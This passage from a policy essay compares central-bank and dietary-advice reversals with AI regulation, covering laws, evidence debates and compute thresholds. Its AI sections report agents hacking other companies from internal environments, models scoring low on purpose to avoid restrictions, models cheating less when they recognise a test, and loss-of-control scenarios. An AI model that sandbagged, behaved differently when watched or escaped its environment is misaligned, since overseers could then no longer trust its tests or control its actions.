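| August 2021 | +18 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| August 2023 | −21 | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| August 2025 | +2 | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| November 2025 | −1 | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| February 2026 | +2 | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| May 2026 | −2 | 4.0% | 3.9% |

Satisfaction has recovered only partly, reaching a high of +6 in May 2025 (Bank of England, 2025). The Bank had by then published Ben Bernanke's criticisms of its forecasting and promised to act on them, but it is not possible to tell from the survey whether admitting the faults helped or hurt. The low point came well after inflation had peaked, when households were facing much higher mortgage rates. In August 2023, 40% of people thought lower interest rates would be best for the economy, compared with 12% two years before. Many may have been unhappy with the higher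 rates as well as the inflation. The Bank also changed survey firms in early 2022, which could account for some of the change in satisfaction.

People's longer-term inflation expectations did not simply follow their satisfaction with the Bank. When satisfaction was lowest, these expectations were no higher than in 2021. In May 2026 satisfaction was 19 points above its low, yet longer-term expectations reached a record high. The Miami Herald's *UK public inflation expectations surged after Iran war, BoE says* (2026) links the rise to energy prices. One likely reason for the mismatch is that people can be dissatisfied with the Bank and still trust it. A homeowner can resent a 5% policy rate precisely because it shows that the Bank is serious about inflation. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the 2021 error weakened the Bank's influence over expectations, though the 2026 figures are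 a worry for the MPC whatever caused them.

### American health agencies after the change of government

In the United States, the new government has changed official advice on several subjects at once, including diet and childhood vaccines. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports a poll of 2,205 adults in March and April. Half trusted health recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), down from 77% a year earlier. Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents, but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans.

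Republican trust did not fall, which suggests that people's reaction to a reversal depends a great deal on who makes it. However, the poll cannot separate the effect of the reversals from that of budget cuts or people's opinion of the president. When the pollsters asked directly, 50% said the new leaders had made them trust federal health advice less and 26% said more, though people are not very reliable judges of why their opinions changed. KFF, a health research organisation, asked voters about one reversal, the shortening of the childhood vaccine schedule. According to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* (2026), 53% said it made them trust the agencies less.

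The new dietary advice is more popular than the agencies. The Harvard poll asked about the whole package and some of its parts.

| Percentage who support | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes to the Guidelines overall | 60 | 83 | 37 |
| Avoiding or sharply limiting added sugar and highly processed food | 90 | 94 | 89 |
| Eating more protein | 85 | 92 | 79 |
| Eating more beef and whole milk | 62 | 80 | 44 |

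Fewer Democrats supported the package than supported any single part they were asked about. They may have disliked a part they weren't asked about, but many were probably judging the government that issued it.

Support also differs from trust in the science. Verasight's *Just one in three Americans trust the new dietary guidelines* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, found that 35% trusted at least "somewhat" that the recommendations rested on sound scientific evidence. Another 24% trusted this "a little", which would bring the total to 59%, so the headline depends heavily on which answers count as trust. Neither poll asked the same questions about the previous edition, so they can't show whether the 2026 changes raised or lowered trust in dietary advice.

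The loss of trust may extend beyond the agencies that changed their advice. In the Harvard poll, trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66% and in local ones from 82% to 70%, although neither wrote the new federal recommendations. Concern about how federal health agencies work also crosses party lines to some extent. About 60% of adults, including 45% of Republicans, agreed that they had made too many decisions without following standard processes.

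## What carries over to AI policy, and what does not

Central bankers and nutrition scientists have had decades to learn which of their decisions needed reversing. Legislators are only now writing the first laws on advanced AI, while researchers still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

The most extreme of these outcomes is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the research with guidance from more than 100 experts. Some experts think even human extinction is plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour early enough. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to act against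 people's intentions, and how much access people will give them.

The survey used evidence from before December 2025 and judged that existing systems could not cause loss of control. In August 2026, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Those break-ins fall well short of the survey's definition of loss of control, but they made the dispute less hypothetical.

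The table shows the main laws and bills as of early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models.

| | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Risk assessments, security and incident reports for the largest models |
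| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
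| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

### Whether to wait for evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Officials may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The 2025 edition of their report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities advanced suddenly. A United Nations panel described the problem similarly in July 2026. Bengio, its co-chair, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic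 harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is true, but both camps can accept it because the lack of a guarantee doesn't establish how large the risk is.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, 2024) argues that policymakers who want "highly committal policy" should hold the risks behind it to a high standard of evidence. It calls for research on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. It also calls for a plan that matches policies to different conditions.

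Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demands for more evidence can become a reason for delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research for decades while their products continued to cause harm. AI companies also hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why. A government that waits for evidence about AI may therefore not receive any unless it first requires companies to report it. Monetary policy is different because statisticians measure inflation every month whether or not the central bank acts.

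Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one.

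The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A duty to report accidents is not "highly committal", and Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting, though they did not say what regulators should do about it. California took roughly this course. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

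The tobacco comparison shows only that industries can misuse a demand for evidence. By 1965, when a cancer doctor urged Congress to wait for "reasonably positive evidence", researchers already had strong evidence that smoking kills. Nobody has comparable evidence about loss of control over AI. Casper and colleagues also slightly underestimate the downsides of process rules. Registering a model is little burden, as they argue, but a poor audit can do harm by reassuring people about a dangerous system.

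### The three fields compared

| | Interest rates | Dietary advice | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before results show | One to three years for inflation | Weeks for blood pressure, decades for heart disease | Days for a failed test, unknown for loss of control |
| Repetitions | Eight Fed decisions a year until 2027, and many other central banks | A new American edition every five years | Many model releases a year, but no catastrophe to learn from |
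| Measuring outcomes | Good, though statisticians revise the figures | Good for deaths, poor for what people ate | Good for test scores, partial for behaviour in use |
| Reversing a decision | Possible at the next meeting, though lost output stays lost | Possible, but nobody can undo years of eating | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one it has published |
| Reaction to the policy | Households and firms change their expectations | Bodies don't react to advice, but shoppers and food companies do | Models may recognise tests, and developers adapt to rules |

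AI developers get more frequent feedback than central bankers do, but mostly about small failures. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Engineers took the successes as a reason to neglect safety warnings. A run of harmless model releases could mislead regulators in the same way, because a model that can't yet escape human control provides little evidence about one that can.

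The Fed could recover from its errors of the 1970s and 2021, and later officials could study them. A government that plans to learn from its mistakes about AI has to assume that the first serious one will also leave time to correct it. That seems likely for fraud, faulty code or most cyberattacks, but experts disagree about whether it is true for loss of control over AI systems.

### When models react to the test

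In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a relationship that holds in past data can fail once a government relies on it, an argument economists call the Lucas critique. Suppose people expect inflation of 2%, and unemployment has fallen by half a point for each point of inflation above that. An adviser might conclude that 4% inflation would permanently lower unemployment by one point. But once people expect 4%, they ask for higher wages and the gain disappears. The estimate was accurate only while people's expectations stayed the same, and the policy changed them.

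When a regulator relies on safety tests, its rules can similarly change the results they depend on. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

Models have also become better at recognising tests. In November 2026 peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A regulator who allowed up to 10% cheating would have passed Fable 5.2 with the extra line and failed it without. peralice calls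 the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment. But Anthropic's audits of a related model, Mythos 5.2, found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company hardly estimated whether this made the model look better or worse.

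That direction matters, and it can go either way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted the results a lot, and telling it a false purpose shifted them a lot in the opposite direction. So a regulator cannot allow for test awareness by subtracting a few points from every score.

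Lucas's followers responded to his critique by building models of how people form expectations. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how an AI model interprets a test, which makes their problem harder. However, developers can retrain a model, which gives them an advantage over central banks, which can't redesign households. Anthropic instructs Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. But Bengio and colleagues warn that penalising evasive behaviour in training can produce models that hide it from monitors.

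Comparing test results with a model's behavior in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, is probably the best available check. It has the same limitation as the Bank of England's comparison of forecasts with outcomes, which is that it comes after the decision. The delay hardly matters for common faults, but the check provides little protection against something a model might do once, when it first gets the chance.

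### The value of keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that an irreversible decision, such as building on wild land, should meet a higher standard when better information is coming. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, makes a similarly irreversible decision, because anyone can copy the weights and nobody can recall the copies.

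In an invented example, publishing a model brings a benefit of 4 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it also lets criminals do damage of 30 in the second period. Researchers will find out at the end of the first period whether it does.

- Publishing now is worth 4 + 4 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- Never publishing is worth 0.
- Waiting, then publishing only if the model is safe, is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

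A company that compared only the first two choices would publish now. Waiting is better, even though it gives up the first period's benefit. The whole 3.2 comes from what the company expects to learn. If it learned nothing, publishing in the second period would be worth 4 − 6 = −2, so it would never publish and would gain nothing by waiting.

The advantage of waiting therefore depends on an answer arriving in time. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting is worth 3.2*q*, which is more than publishing now only when *q* is above 62.5%. Researchers may well be able to tell within a year whether a particular model helps people make weapons. The dispute about whether today's training methods will work on far more capable systems could last much longer, so the case for a pause that only waits for agreement on it is weaker.

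A hosted model, which the company runs on its own computers and can switch off, does better than either choice. In the example it is worth 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2, because the company collects the first benefit and withdraws the model if it proves dangerous. But this assumes that the model does no damage before the company withdraws it, and that the company can still switch it off. It could not switch off a system that had escaped its control, which might happen before anyone outside the company had used the system. That is a good reason for the SAFE AI Act to require tests before companies use a model internally as well as before they release it.

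Critics of restrictions object that delay can be irreversible too. Patients may die while a useful drug goes undiscovered, and a less careful competitor may take the lead and keep it. A licensing system also creates agencies and licensed companies with an interest in its survival, much as banks adapted to the large reserves that QE created. In the example, publishing now is better if waiting causes a permanent loss greater than 1.2.

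The argument for keeping options open favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always restriction, so officials have to judge case by case. An expiry date can make a restriction easier to undo, just as hosting a model instead of publishing its weights makes its release easier to undo. When the possible harm is extinction, though, delay is far easier to reverse than the harm, since later generations could recover some of the benefits of a delayed technology.

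### Policies for people who expect different futures

In AI policy, the rival models that officials might hedge across are closer to whole worldviews. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did, which would leave institutions time to adapt. They also reject the usual way of combining views. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted by Casper and colleagues, they say estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI "is not meaningful" because "we have no past data". Others expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within years. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote in early December 2026 that "we approach superintelligence".

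The table gives a rough assessment of four policies under each view.

| | If AI spreads slowly | If superintelligence may be near |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Cheap and useful | Useful but far from enough |
| Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | The main protection | Helpful for some risks |
| A licence before release | Costly, and protects large companies from rivals | Possibly the last check before serious harm |
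| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | A high price for little benefit | Perhaps the most important measure |

The policies in the first two rows are easy to support under both views. *AI 2027* forecasts that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared conclusions with several of its authors, which included support for transparency and auditing. People who disagree about much else can therefore support laws like California's for their own reasons.

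The last two rows have no comfortable compromise, as was true of some of the economic models that Levin and Williams compared. A weak limit on capabilities might have most of the drawbacks of a strict one if no limit was needed, and still give too little protection if one was. Choosing by the worst case would lead to strict limits, but it would give great power to whoever describes the most frightening scenario. Legislators can pass the shared measures without resolving the dispute, but they can't avoid taking a side on licensing and limits, because leaving them out also relies on one side being right.

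### Promises that begin with "if"

The nearest thing in AI to a monetary policy rule is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified precaution if a model reaches a specified level of ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025.

Such a rule can work under uncertainty if it specifies who bears the burden of proof. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. This approach would have been hard to defend for dietary fat, where wrong advice also does harm, but extra filters on questions about pathogens inconvenience few people.

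AI companies face the same temptation as a central bank that promises low inflation and then prefers to surprise people with higher inflation. A promise to hold back a model is easy to keep until the model is ready and a competitor is about to release one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

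California's SB 53 makes the promise harder to drop. Large developers must write, publish and follow their own framework, and if they change it substantially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. House bills in 2015 and 2017 would have imposed a very similar requirement on the Fed. The idea suits AI companies better than the Fed because they have no official independence to protect. But a company can still write a weak framework, since SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard.

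The Trump administration has mostly decided case by case. It directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities. Later it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Officials could act within weeks on a danger no statute had anticipated, but neither companies nor the public could predict what would lead to the next request.

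In September six companies signed an accord with the White House on audits and internal controls. Duball described it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

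### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Regulators can't tell how dangerous a model is before they examine it, so several laws use training computation to decide which models to examine. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and the state's stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

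A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Doubling the number of parameters would put it well over.

Developers can measure computation fairly well, but nobody knows how much of it makes a model dangerous. This is almost the reverse of the difficulty with r*, which central banks would know how to use if they could measure it. The relation between computation and ability also changes over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that would need 9 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁶, California's threshold, in two years. Bengio and colleagues add that recent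 progress has come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training and from computation during use, which a threshold on training computation can partly or wholly miss.

Casper and colleagues accept that computation is a poor measure of risk but defend using it to decide who must register a model, because if the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. They would want a much more careful analysis of costs and benefits before using a threshold to decide which models a company may release. This distinction is sensible and could have helped central banks in the 1970s, when they kept interest rates low for years based on doubtful estimates of the output gap that were only good enough to start an investigation.

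The SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Like the difference rule that Orphanides and Williams proposed for interest rates, a limit on growth doesn't require officials to know what level is dangerous. They would still need a trustworthy measure of capabilities, which is hard to get from models that may score badly on purpose. Limits on computation avoid this problem but would miss progress from better methods.

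### Revising faster than once every five years

The length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to Bengio and colleagues. If that continues, that length will grow almost sixfold in 18 months and nearly four-hundredfold in five years. Reviewing AI policy every five years, as the Dietary Guidelines are reviewed, would be far too slow.

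Lawmakers have partly allowed for this. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature still has to act on the advice. The European Commission has to review the whole AI Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, but it can change the computation threshold sooner. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish yearly reports, as well as briefs on fast-moving subjects, according to its *Preliminary Report*. Yearly reports can still fall behind. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could not yet work on their own for long, and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents came to light within six months.

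Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The FOMC similarly makes ordinary decisions on a schedule but can meet at any time.

Elections can also change AI policy as abruptly as they changed dietary advice. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it after taking office in January 2025. The revocation may have ended a plan to make developers report on their models and computation. By the summer of 2026, Trump's own officials were asking companies to restrict new models, a change clearly influenced by new evidence about cyber capabilities.

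### Publishing disagreement without publishing the test

Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor belonged to the writing group for Bengio's 2026 survey, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. The survey describes several of the disagreements among its contributors, but it doesn't report who holds which view or how many agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers only what researchers agree on. One point of agreement is useful to legislators, which is that governments should set up reporting systems that generate evidence about advanced AI.

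These surveys resemble the reports of dietary panels more than the minutes of the Bank of England. A legislator can learn from them that experts disagree about loss of control, but not whether the split is nine to one or five to four. Each contributor could add a signed paragraph giving a rough probability and the evidence that would change their mind, as MPC members now explain their votes. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably decline to give a probability, but their reasons would be informative. Readers would also need to know which contributors have financial ties to AI companies. Casper and colleagues found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* didn't list industry ties held by five of its seventeen authors.

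The White House has published less. In August it announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but, as *AISN #79* reported, decided not to release it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government considers dangerous or whether it treats companies alike.

There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy in AI testing that doesn't apply to central banks. If evaluators publish their questions, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and future models may recognise the test. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months. But this argument supports hiding only the questions. The government could publish the standards, the results and the evaluators' disagreements at once, and release the questions after it stops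 using them, much as the FOMC releases its transcripts after five years.
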